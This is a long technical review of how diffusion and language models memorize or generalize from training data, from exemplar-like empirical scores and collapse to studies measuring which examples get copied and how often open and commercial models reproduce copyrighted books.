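A diffusion network learns to estimate the noise in a picture, which is equivalent to estimating the clean picture. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Training penalizes the squared error, so the best estimate is the average of these clean pictures, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy picture.

The score is the direction of change that would raise the probability of the noisy picture fastest (formally, the gradient of the log of the probability density). If the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, then

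score(x) = (best estimate of the clean picture − x) / σ²

The score therefore points from the noisy picture x towards the best estimate, and a network that has learned one has learned the other.

Developers only have a finite set of training examples. For a network that fits them perfectly, the only candidates are the examples themselves, so the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

best estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

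Here |x − xᵢ| is the distance between the noisy picture and example xᵢ. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call the corresponding score the "exact empirical score". It is the score of a distribution with a Gaussian bump of width σ on every training example. A perfectly fitted diffusion model is therefore an exemplar model, and the noise level sets the width of its bumps. The weights follow Nosofsky's similarity formula with the exponent ω set to 2.

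The earlier category with members at 1, 2, 3 and 9 shows the effect of the noise level. Suppose the noisy value is 2.7.

| Noise level (σ) | Best estimate | Close to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.72 | The average of all four members (3.75) |
| 2 | 2.13 | The average of 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | The single member 3 |

With heavy noise, the formula gives nearly the prototype of the whole category. With moderate noise it gives nearly the average of the closest group, and with slight noise it gives one stored exemplar.

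Each sample from an ordinary kernel density estimate is a training example plus noise as wide as the kernel. A diffusion sampler shrinks the kernels to nothing as it removes noise, so a model that fit its training data perfectly would produce only copies. However, it would return every training example equally often, so its output would be as varied as the training data.

### Speciation and collapse

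Biroli and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to work out when a picture generated by a perfectly fitted model settles on a class and when it settles on a particular training example. At first, noise dominates and the picture could still turn into anything. At a point called speciation, it settles on one class, such as horses rather than cars. It then takes on the features of that class but could still become many different members of it. At a later point, called collapse, it settles on one training example.

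*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) illustrates this with six training points on a line, in two clusters centred on −1 and 1. The paper follows 16 trajectories from different starting values. The best estimates began near the average of all six points, then split towards the averages of the two clusters, and only much later towards the individual points.

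If each cluster is a single point, the first split happens when the noise level falls to 1, half the distance between the clusters. Above that level, the two bumps add up to a single peak at 0. Below it, 0 becomes a valley between two peaks, and each trajectory heads for one of them. In one dimension, adding noise can merge peaks but never create new ones. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) links this merging to mean-shift clustering, a method that groups data points by the peak they lead to. As the noise falls during generation, the model therefore passes through several of the representations that Lee and Vanpaemel described, from one overall average to group averages to separate exemplars.

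For images, speciation occurs when the noise falls to about the size of the data's variation in the direction where the data vary most. Biroli and colleagues checked this by pausing a trajectory, making two copies and continuing each with different random noise. With two equally common classes, copies made early ended in the same class about half the time, while copies made after speciation nearly always did. Speciation may also explain why guidance has most of its effect at intermediate noise levels.

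Speciation would happen even with unlimited data, because the classes are a real feature of the data, whereas collapse happens because the training set is finite. When a noisy picture is made from one training example, that example is normally the closest to it, but all the others together might outweigh it. Each extra dimension adds to the distance between the picture and an unrelated example, so the weight of an unrelated example shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The other examples can make up for this and prevent collapse only if their number grows exponentially too.

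The simplest case is an image with d pixels that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Biroli and colleagues' criterion then puts collapse at noise level σ when the number of training images is

n = (1 + 1/σ²)^(d/2)

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions. A developer would need 2^512 images, or about 10^154, to delay collapse until the noise is no larger than the variation in the pixels. With 32,768 images, collapse would occur while the noise was still seven times as large as that variation.

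Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so photographs behave as if they had far fewer dimensions, and the true numbers are less extreme. Collapse still comes early, though. In a test by Bertrand and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the perfect solution pointed to a single training image before a fifth of the generation process was over, according to Mirafzali and Marinescu.

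In *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) found the same two transitions in diffusion models for discrete data, such as text. They too assumed a perfect fit, so their result doesn't show how often real models copy.

### Why trained models usually don't copy

One reason diffusion models can avoid copying their training examples is that developers stop training early enough. For *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and examined the outputs as training continued. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

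In the study's main network, which had 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copying began after about 300 steps for each image in the dataset, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 9 million for 30,000. A developer who stops training between these two points gets good images without copies. With fewer than about 330 images, copying begins before quality levels off.

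Larger datasets delay copying even when the network sees each image as often as it would in a smaller dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the entire dataset at every training step, so that the number of times each image was repeated depended only on the number of steps. The delay was still proportional to the size of the dataset.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the empirical score. It has a smooth part, which would be nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and an irregular part that depends on the particular images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and take longer to learn the irregular part when there are more images. A simplified network that the researchers could analyse mathematically had the same two training times.

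Doubling a network's width roughly halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began, so the smallest dataset that allowed good images without copying stayed about the same. But the networks had at most 16 million parameters, and the researchers trained them with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while most developers use another method, Adam. In tests on synthetic data with Adam, the two times were also separate but came after far fewer steps, so the figure of 300 steps per image doesn't carry over to commercial models.

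Bertrand and colleagues found that networks trained on the exact weighted average generalized at least as well as networks trained the ordinary way, where the target for each noisy picture comes from one particular clean picture. This suggests that the randomness of ordinary targets isn't what stops networks from fitting the examples too closely. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the new images came from the network's failure to fit the perfect solution early in generation.

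#### Limits set by the network

If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent a separate bump for every example, and it won't copy however long training lasts. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then gave both the same starting noise. With small training sets, the networks returned different training images. With large ones, they produced high-quality faces that were almost identical to each other, which is evidence that they weren't copying.

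If the two networks had been copying from their separate datasets, they would not have agreed, so they must have learned something general about faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to the networks' bias towards smooth functions that follow the shapes in an image.

Agreement between networks doesn't prove that either has learned the full range of the data. Maillard and Goldt show that two simple linear models can agree closely while both miss the most important factor behind the variation, because that factor is only one of very many dimensions. Two models could also agree because they learned the same few modes and missed the rest. The experiment is therefore good evidence against copying but much weaker evidence about output diversity.

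Kamb and Ganguli explain how convolutional networks avoid copying whole pictures. A convolutional network computes each part of a picture from its surroundings, using the same rule everywhere. It can't reproduce the empirical score, because that requires comparing whole pictures. They derived the best score possible under these limits. After they had set the size of the surroundings for each noise level, this score predicted the outputs of trained convolutional networks with high accuracy. The outputs were mosaics of small patches from different training images. These networks still resemble an exemplar model, but their exemplars are patches, so the whole picture can be new.

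This focus on small areas seems to come at least partly from the statistics of the training images rather than the design of the network. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe work by Lukoianov and colleagues, who found the same focus in the best possible linear denoiser for natural images, which has no built-in restriction to nearby pixels. On aligned photographs of faces, that denoiser also used distant pixels. Combining this pattern with Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the most accurate predictions so far.

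At moderate and high noise levels, trained networks are closer to a prototype model. Wang and Vastola found that the networks' scores resemble those of a single bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance as the data, which is the parametric estimate that corresponds to prototype theory. This distribution can reproduce the coarse structure of generated images, but trained networks differ from it substantially at intermediate noise levels.

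A trained network also differs from an exemplar model with wider bumps. Widening the bumps on whole images moves samples away from the narrow region of possible pictures that look realistic. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu's summary, Farghly and colleagues showed that smoothing the score instead spreads probability along that region while keeping samples close to it. A model can fill the gaps between examples this way without making its pictures noisy.

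### Memorized, spurious and generalized outputs

An associative memory is a neural network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. In the kind that John Hopfield introduced in 1982, each stored pattern lies at a low point of an "energy" function, and the network moves downhill until it reaches a low point. The starting states that lead to the same low point form its basin of attraction. A classical Hopfield network can store about 14 random patterns for every 100 neurons. As the number of patterns approaches and passes this limit, low points that match no stored pattern become common. Researchers call these spurious states and long regarded them as errors.

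Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues that spurious states are the first sign that a diffusion model can produce something new. The empirical score corresponds to an energy function with the same form as a modern associative memory's, in which the training examples are the stored patterns. Two patterns can share a low point in energy that matches neither, and this is a spurious state. For example, if a category had members only at 1 and 3, bumps of width 1.2 around them would add up to a single peak at 2, where the energy would be lowest. A perfectly fitted model would eventually separate the two members as its bumps shrank, but a trained network may never do so.

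To make the energy visible, Pham trained small models on points from a circle, where it is easy to plot in two dimensions.

| Training points | Low points of the learned energy |
|---|---|
| 2 | At the training points |
| 9 | Some in new places, with lower energy than the training points nearby |
| 1,000 | An almost level ring along the whole circle |

In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues trained models on datasets of 38 different sizes from each of four image collections. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They classed an output as memorized if it nearly matched a training image, spurious if it nearly matched another output but no training image, and generalized if it nearly matched neither.

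With small datasets, almost all outputs were memorized. As the datasets grew, generalized outputs replaced them, and spurious outputs peaked briefly during the transition. One model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve. Its training data included many shirts with two sleeves or none, but did not include this one-sleeved shirt.

To check that the repeated images really were low points, Pham measured how much noise could be added to an output before the model failed to recover it. Memorized outputs generally had the largest basins of attraction, followed by spurious ones, while generalized outputs had almost none. The curvature of the energy around each output was a less reliable guide, and the three types overlapped heavily on CIFAR-10. Pham also examined a few hand-picked outputs of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The possible spurious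 states resembled a training image but differed in details such as the pattern of a rug. These cases don't show how common such states are in large models.

Whether an output counts as spurious or generalized also depends on how many images the researchers generate. When they generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, they found more spurious outputs around the peak. An image that the model would repeat only once in a million attempts would almost certainly count as generalized in either test. Pham says the results don't prove that spurious states cause generalization.

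Text diffusion models changed in a similar way as their training data grew. Pham trained models of three sizes on increasing shares of a set of sentences, then randomly replaced some of the words in a sentence and had the models restore them. With little data, the models restored training sentences perfectly and failed on new ones. With more data, the success rates on training and new sentences converged, though larger models needed more data for this. Even then, the models restored some words with near certainty. Pham interprets this as the models recalling some words in a sentence and creating others, but some of the near-certain words may have been easy to predict from grammar.

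### Blends and prototypes

Spurious states could arguably be called prototypes. Like many prototypes, a spurious state matches no real example, and the model reaches it from many starting points. Some spurious states are also averages. In a modern associative memory, a temperature setting determines whether a low point is a single stored pattern, the average of several similar ones, or the average of all of them. This setting corresponds to the noise level in a diffusion model. The average of several similar patterns is a prototype for that group, and the network produces it without storing a separate summary.

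The shirt with one sleeve, however, combines features of different shirts but is neither an average shirt nor one most people would consider typical. Pham's test requires only that an output be new and that the model repeat it. It does not measure how close the output is to the centre of its category.

The average of all the points on a circle is its centre, so a prototype of the whole category would be there. Pham found that with infinitely many training points and very little noise, the energy is approximately (R − 1)², where R is the distance from the centre of a circle of radius 1. The energy is lowest on the circle and higher at the centre, so a model that has learned the circle well would almost never produce the prototype.

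"Blend" is therefore a safer name for spurious states in general, because "prototype" fits only those that average a group of similar examples. Researchers could identify prototypes by comparing each spurious image with the average of its nearest training images and asking people how typical the image looks.

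## Are common or rare training examples memorized first?

Bonnaire and colleagues measured when a diffusion model begins to copy its training images, but not which images it copies first. If it copies typical images first, copying may be part of the same tendency that makes language models compare time to a river, but if it copies unusual ones first, copying works against that tendency. There is evidence for both, partly because researchers define memorization differently.

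### Why either order is plausible

A model might memorize rare examples first because, once it has learned the general patterns, most of its remaining error comes from examples that don't fit them. These examples then have a large influence on further training. In Pham's account of diffusion models, an isolated example also tends to get its own low point, while crowded examples can merge into a shared one.

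Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why a model that classifies images should memorize rare examples. A class such as birds contains many subgroups, and some of them appear only once in the training data. A one-off photograph may be an outlier, or it may represent a subgroup that will turn up again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the model does best to memorize the labels of all such photographs. Feldman calculated the effect on accuracy for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples would be the only one from their subgroup, and a classifier that didn't fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

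Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random subsets and compared how often models labelled a photograph correctly when it was in their training data and when it was not. For about 32 percent of the photographs, including the photograph raised this rate by at least 30 percentage points. These photographs were a mix of atypical and mislabelled images. Removing them all from the training data lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

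This is good evidence that classifiers benefit from memorizing rare examples. But it concerns which labels they have memorized by the end of training, not the order in which they memorized them. A classifier can also memorize the label "bus" for an unusual photograph without storing enough of the photograph to reproduce it.

Models might memorize common examples first because repetition reinforces them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often models generated passages from their training data without being prompted for them. The models generated a passage that appeared 10 times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model that had memorized its data perfectly would generate it only 10 times as often. Models trained on deduplicated data generated about one-twentieth as much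 of their training text.

The same reasoning may apply to the parts of an example. A photograph of a smiling woman with brown hair may be unique, but smiles and brown hair each appear thousands of times in the training data.

Rarity might also make no difference to when an example is memorized. Many researchers, including Bonnaire and colleagues, describe a whole dataset as being memorized after a certain amount of training. That description would be accurate if a model began to copy all its examples at about the same time.

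### Strings built from common parts

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of common parts from the effect of repetition by training diffusion models on artificial strings that each appeared only once. They generated the strings with the Random Hierarchy Model, a set of rules that builds a string in levels, much as a scene is made of objects and objects are made of parts.

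In a small version, the symbol a can become df, dd or fd, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then d can become hh, gi or hg, and f can become ig, ii or gh, each with a probability of one third. The string hhig comes from df, so its probability is 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.067. The string ighh comes from fd, so its probability is only about 0.011. Each string might appear once in the training data, but hhig uses a more common rule.

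The full version has four levels of rules, with six symbols at each level and four rules per symbol. It can produce about 6.4 billion strings of 16 characters, of which the researchers used 20,000 for training. The rules were equally likely at three of the levels. At the other level, the four rules had unequal probabilities, set by an exponent α. When α is 1, the probabilities are 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent, and a larger α favours the most common rule more.

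A string's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the rules that produced it. It therefore resembles Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score, which is high for a member whose attributes are common in its category. The strings with the highest log-probabilities are typical in this sense, but they are particular training examples, not averages.

The researchers measured complete memorization as the share of a model's outputs that exactly matched a training string. They also recorded when each training string first appeared among 100,000 outputs. Partial memorization is harder to measure, because a model that has only learned the rules will sometimes produce a part that happens to be in the training data. They corrected for this with the formula

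λ = (m − f) / (1 − f)

Here m is the share of the model's valid parts that match the training data, and f is the share of all possible valid parts that the training data contain. Each part was half of a string, or eight characters. If the training data contain 20 percent of the possible halves, a model that follows the rules without copying will match 20 percent of the time, and λ will be 0. If 60 percent of the model's halves match, λ is 0.5, which is consistent with the model copying half of them and generating the rest from the rules.

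The models learned to produce valid new strings before they began to copy. On average, the more probable a training string was under the rules, the earlier they copied it. No string appeared twice in the training data, so repetition can't explain this. With α at 1, a model that had learned the rules perfectly and memorized nothing would produce at most about three training strings in 100,000 attempts, so luck can't explain it either.

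The models copied common and rare strings at about the same time in only one case, when the unequal rules were at the top level. The researchers suggest that diffusion models may not form a representation of the top symbol at all, or that copies of the models were saved too rarely to detect a small difference.

If rare strings take longer to memorize, a dataset with more of them should take longer too. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues confirmed this by varying α. The more evenly they spread probability over the rules, the later the models memorized the data. Unequal rules at the top level delayed memorization more than unequal rules lower down. Slower memorization of rare strings doesn't easily explain that delay, because it was largest where the models showed no preference for common strings. The researchers suggest it arises partly because each string uses a top-level rule once and a bottom-level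 rule eight times, so the models train on top-level rules less often.

#### Common parts before whole copies

The models began to copy halves of strings before the researchers could detect copies of whole strings, and they copied halves made with the most common rule fastest. As copies of whole strings began to appear, the models also overused the most common rule and underused the rarer ones, compared with the training data, so even their new strings were less varied than they should have been. The researchers call this overuse of the most common rule "slop", and it arose without preference tuning or a lowered temperature.

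The share of valid outputs fell during this period. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that storing examples took up capacity the networks had used for the rules, which would explain why the share fell less in larger networks.

The smallest network barely reached 10 percent complete copies after 100,000 passes through the data, but it still copied parts of training examples and had the longest period of overproduction. A developer who chooses a small network to avoid copying may therefore get blander outputs. Stopping training as soon as the error on new data started to rise usually avoided overproduction, but the margin was sometimes small.

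#### Photographs of faces

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. They used 38 of the labels to estimate how common each face was, allowing for attributes that tend to occur together. At intervals during training, they generated 50,000 images and counted copies with Bonnaire and colleagues' test.

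The model again copied faces with common features earlier. After its images were good but before it copied on a large scale, its average output also had more common features than before. With a smaller network, this period lasted longer and copying began later. In another test with only 1,000 photographs, copies rose to 98 percent of outputs, and the model still tended to copy common faces first, though the trend was less regular.

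A "rare" face here is one with unusual labelled attributes, so a common face against a strange background counts as common. The average times can include only photographs that the model copied at some point, and copies made up just 29 percent of its outputs in the larger test. If the model was less likely ever to copy rare faces, these averages understate the difference.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

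Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether next-token prediction models have the same bias. Earlier findings on language models are mixed, partly because these models reproduce several kinds of text.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of open language models. It counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The paper sorts memorized passages into three categories. Recitation covers passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, such as software licences or Bible verses. Reconstruction covers passages that follow a simple pattern, such as numbered lists, which a model could complete without having seen them. Recollection covers all other memorized passages.

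Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text in models of every size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5 percent of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.3 percent in the largest. Most training text presumably appears only a few times, so even the largest model was probably much less likely to memorize any one rare passage than a duplicated one.

Among rarely seen passages, those with rare tokens were less likely to be memorized. The models memorized best when a surprising opening led to a predictable continuation. Prashanth and colleagues explain that a surprising opening often has only one continuation, so it identifies the passage, while an ordinary opening could have many. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models are less likely to memorize text when many different continuations follow the same opening.

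Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 32 recited and 32 recollected passages through Pythia's training, along with similar passages that the final model could not reproduce. The model's error on recited passages diverged from that on the comparison passages after 256 training steps, while recollected passages took about 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1 percent of training. Duplicated text came first here too, but the result can't show whether common parts matter without repetition.

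Eichin and colleagues also examined why recited passages need repetition. At many points in training, they simulated one training step and checked whether it would improve or worsen the model's prediction of each passage. Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about recited passages, but had little effect on recollected ones. The model may need to see recited text often because it keeps forgetting it. The recollected group contains only rare passages that the final model had memorized, so the comparison can't show how many other rare passages the model learned and then forgot.

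As with the diffusion models, exact copying came later than partial learning. By step 10,000, Pythia's most likely next token was already correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized passages, nearly double the share for the comparison passages. Eichin and colleagues did not apply a correction like λ, so some of those tokens may just have been easy to predict.

### Measures that favour rare text

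Rare text comes out ahead when researchers subtract what a model could have predicted anyway. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's definition to text:

memorization of x = accuracy on x after training with x − accuracy on x after training without x

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents. A document's memorization score is the share of its next tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the share for models trained without it. Unusual text scored highest, such as tables, passages in several languages and articles in capital letters. One all-capitals news report scored 0.65. A stock-market article that closely matched many others scored only 0.04, because models trained without it still had similar articles in their training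 data.

Scores peaked at intermediate difficulty, however, not for the rarest text. The hardest documents, which included badly formatted text and some foreign-language text, scored low because models predicted them poorly even after training on them for 60 passes. To score high, a document had to be unusual enough that a model could predict it well only after training on it, but regular enough for the model to learn.

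*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures, in bits, how much information a model stores about a text. A text to which a model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. The paper compares the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. It counts the bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference as "unintended memorization", and what the reference can already predict as generalization.

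In a small model trained on English web text without duplicates, the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

Morris and colleagues also found that, with a large enough training set, models completed passages from the set word for word about as often as passages outside it. In data without duplicates, a successful completion may therefore show only that the text was predictable. This objection doesn't apply to the artificial strings in the diffusion experiments, because a model that hadn't memorized any of the 20,000 strings would almost never produce one by chance.

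### How much of the conflict comes from definitions

A model can store more information about a rare text and still be far more likely to produce a common one. The table gives an invented example.

| | Common text | Rare text |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed by the reference model | 30 | 100 |
| Bits needed by the trained model | 10 | 40 |
| Unintended memorization, in bits | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that the trained model produces it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 trillion |

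The model has stored three times as much about the rare text, but it is a billion times as likely to produce the common one. Unintended memorization of a text also can't exceed the number of bits the reference model needs to encode it, so a common text, which needs fewer bits, has a lower maximum score.

*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real text. As the researchers increased the pressure on a model to memorize, its error on rare sequences fell from 36.8 to 29.7, the largest improvement of any group. But rare sequences remained harder to predict than frequent ones, so which group leads depends on whether we measure the improvement or the resulting error.

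The order can reverse within the same training runs, depending on how memorization is measured. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained the language model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. When they counted a string as memorized once its error fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string after 6 passes through the data, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. When they compared the error on each string with that of a model that had not trained on it, the rarest came first and the most frequent last. Frequent strings share more rules with the other strings, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen them. Not every grammar they tested gave this exact reversal.

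This grammar builds strings in levels, much like the Random Hierarchy Model, so the experiment partly answers the question about next-token models. They too reach a low error on common strings first. But these strings were also repeated more often in the training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having common parts. A direct test would train a next-token model on strings that each appear once, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues did with diffusion models.

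Different definitions of memorization may also explain a disagreement about entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an "Entropy-Memorization Law" under which models memorize predictable text more easily. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models guessed low-entropy random strings better at first but then memorized them more slowly than high-entropy ones. Whether predictable text is easier to memorize may depend on whether those early correct guesses count as memorization.

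Time to first copy is similarly ambiguous, because it depends on how often a model produces an example as well as how well it has stored it. If a diffusion model has stored two faces equally well but tends to generate common features, the more common face will probably appear first. The finding by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about what a model copies first than about what it stores first.

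Differing definitions of memorization explain only part of the conflict. Morris and colleagues' model reproduced a rare Japanese passage word for word, which counts as memorization under almost any definition, while Prashanth and colleagues found that rare tokens make a rarely seen passage harder to memorize. The amount of training may matter, since a small model trained on the same text many times can learn passages that a larger model would not learn after a few exposures.

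Which examples appear memorized probably also depends on how researchers obtain the copies. Kandpal et al. and Aparicio Rodriguez et al. let their models generate freely, and the copies were mostly of duplicated text or examples with common parts. Morris et al. gave their model the first token of the Japanese passage, and few other passages in English web text could have started that way. A model may not reproduce a rare example in ordinary use but still do so when someone supplies the example's opening words.

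## When do models reproduce protected text, images and characters?

A model can store a passage in its weights without ever reproducing it for an ordinary user. For copyright, it also matters whether the passage comes out through extraction, where someone deliberately tries to recover it, or through ordinary regurgitation, where it appears in an answer to someone who wanted something else, such as a tutorial or a travel blog.

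### The 50-token threshold

To show that a model has memorized a passage, researchers usually check whether it can reproduce at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 words, because shorter matches are often coincidences. If a model gives each token of an unremarkable sentence a probability of 90 percent, it will produce 10 in a row 35 percent of the time, but 50 in a row only 0.5 percent of the time.

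Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured the problem on Wikipedia. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the beginnings of passages it had trained on and of similar passages it could not have seen. When the test covered the next 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5 percent of the training passages. It completed unseen passages about a quarter as often, so roughly a quarter of its apparent successes were false positives. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent for training passages and 0.02 percent for unseen ones, according to Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*

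The comparison with unseen text matters more than the number 50. One earlier method counted a quotation as memorized if a prompt shorter than the quotation could elicit it. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed this test. But Cooper and colleagues also got a pass for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. Morris and colleagues found similar completion rates for seen and unseen passages, which is a good reason to make this comparison each time, but extraction still has some value as evidence.

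A model can also memorize text that nobody could extract. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave unseen 50-token passages from books such low probabilities that even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorized. No one could sample the model often enough to see that passage appear.

### Which books open models have memorized

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have trained on. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

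The researchers moved through each book in small steps, giving the model 50 tokens at each step and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one extractable passage. As a check, they ran the procedure on four books published after the Llama models were trained and found almost no extractable text except copyright notices and popular quotations.

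Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized a few books almost entirely. The table shows coverage for three models trained on Books3, using a stricter minimum probability of 1 percent.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
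| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. George Orwell's *1984* was also extractable from beginning to end, but only in short pieces. For other books, the amount that can be extracted depends on the length of the prompt. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

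The most heavily memorized books are often famous, probably largely because their text is copied more often. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete a few passages in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates that quote widely copied text, including parts of the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

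But fame alone doesn't make a model reproduce a book. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49 percent for *The Alchemist*, a worldwide bestseller, while two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had 4 and 6 percent. The developers' training choices must matter too, such as how often they repeat the data and whether they remove duplicates. Since most developers don't disclose how many copies of a book they used, outsiders can't fully separate the effect of fame from that of repetition.

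Barmina and colleagues studied models with public training data, so they could count how many times each long passage that a model reproduced appeared in that data. The median was between 4 and 149, depending on the model and the prompt. Repetition makes copying more likely, but it isn't necessary, because some of the reproduced passages appeared only once.

### Copying in ordinary use

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots from four companies on 3,696 harmless prompts, such as requests for stories, reviews and tutorials. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of text from the web. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 percent of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in that web text.

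This figure is easy to misread because it counts matches of 50 characters, while 50 tokens usually take up 150 to 200. Some of the matching strings were distinctive, but others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Only about 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included a computer program for a tutorial and 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

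People used fewer of these strings than models did. For stories, explanations and film reviews, the median human text contained none, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5 percent. The human average for film reviews exceeded 7 percent, mainly because some reviewers had copied other people's reviews outright.

To see how much of the overlap came from memorization, Aerni and colleagues asked each model to write news articles about events from before and after its training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorization therefore explains much of the overlap in news articles, but perhaps half of it comes from phrases that would suit almost any news story. Models copied about as much at a temperature of 0 as at 0.7, although at 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

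Barmina and colleagues used the stricter threshold of 50 tokens and searched the complete training data of three base models. They removed any ordinary prompt that appeared in the training data. The table gives the range across models and datasets.

| Prompt | Outputs with at least 50 copied tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
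| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

When a prompt came from a training document, the model correctly continued that document in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so tests that check only for the expected continuation would miss it.

Without a prompt, the models mostly reproduced text that exists in many copies, such as software licences, code and standard notices. A base model seems to default to very common text when it has no prompt. But repetition doesn't explain all of the copying. When the researchers counted only passages that occurred once in the training data, one of the models, Comma, still copied slightly more often without a prompt (6.6 percent of outputs) than when prompted with the openings of documents (5.1 percent).

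Copying from ordinary prompts can be even rarer. *Mimir* (2026) describes an audit of a small model trained only on data its developers had permission to use. The model's responses to 1,000 everyday prompts in English and Danish contained two matches of 50 tokens or more. None of these base-model results transfers directly to chatbots, because post-training may make copying more or less likely.

### The dispute over "Alignment Whack-a-Mole"

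People who set out to recover text can get much more. In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues) reported recovering long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models.

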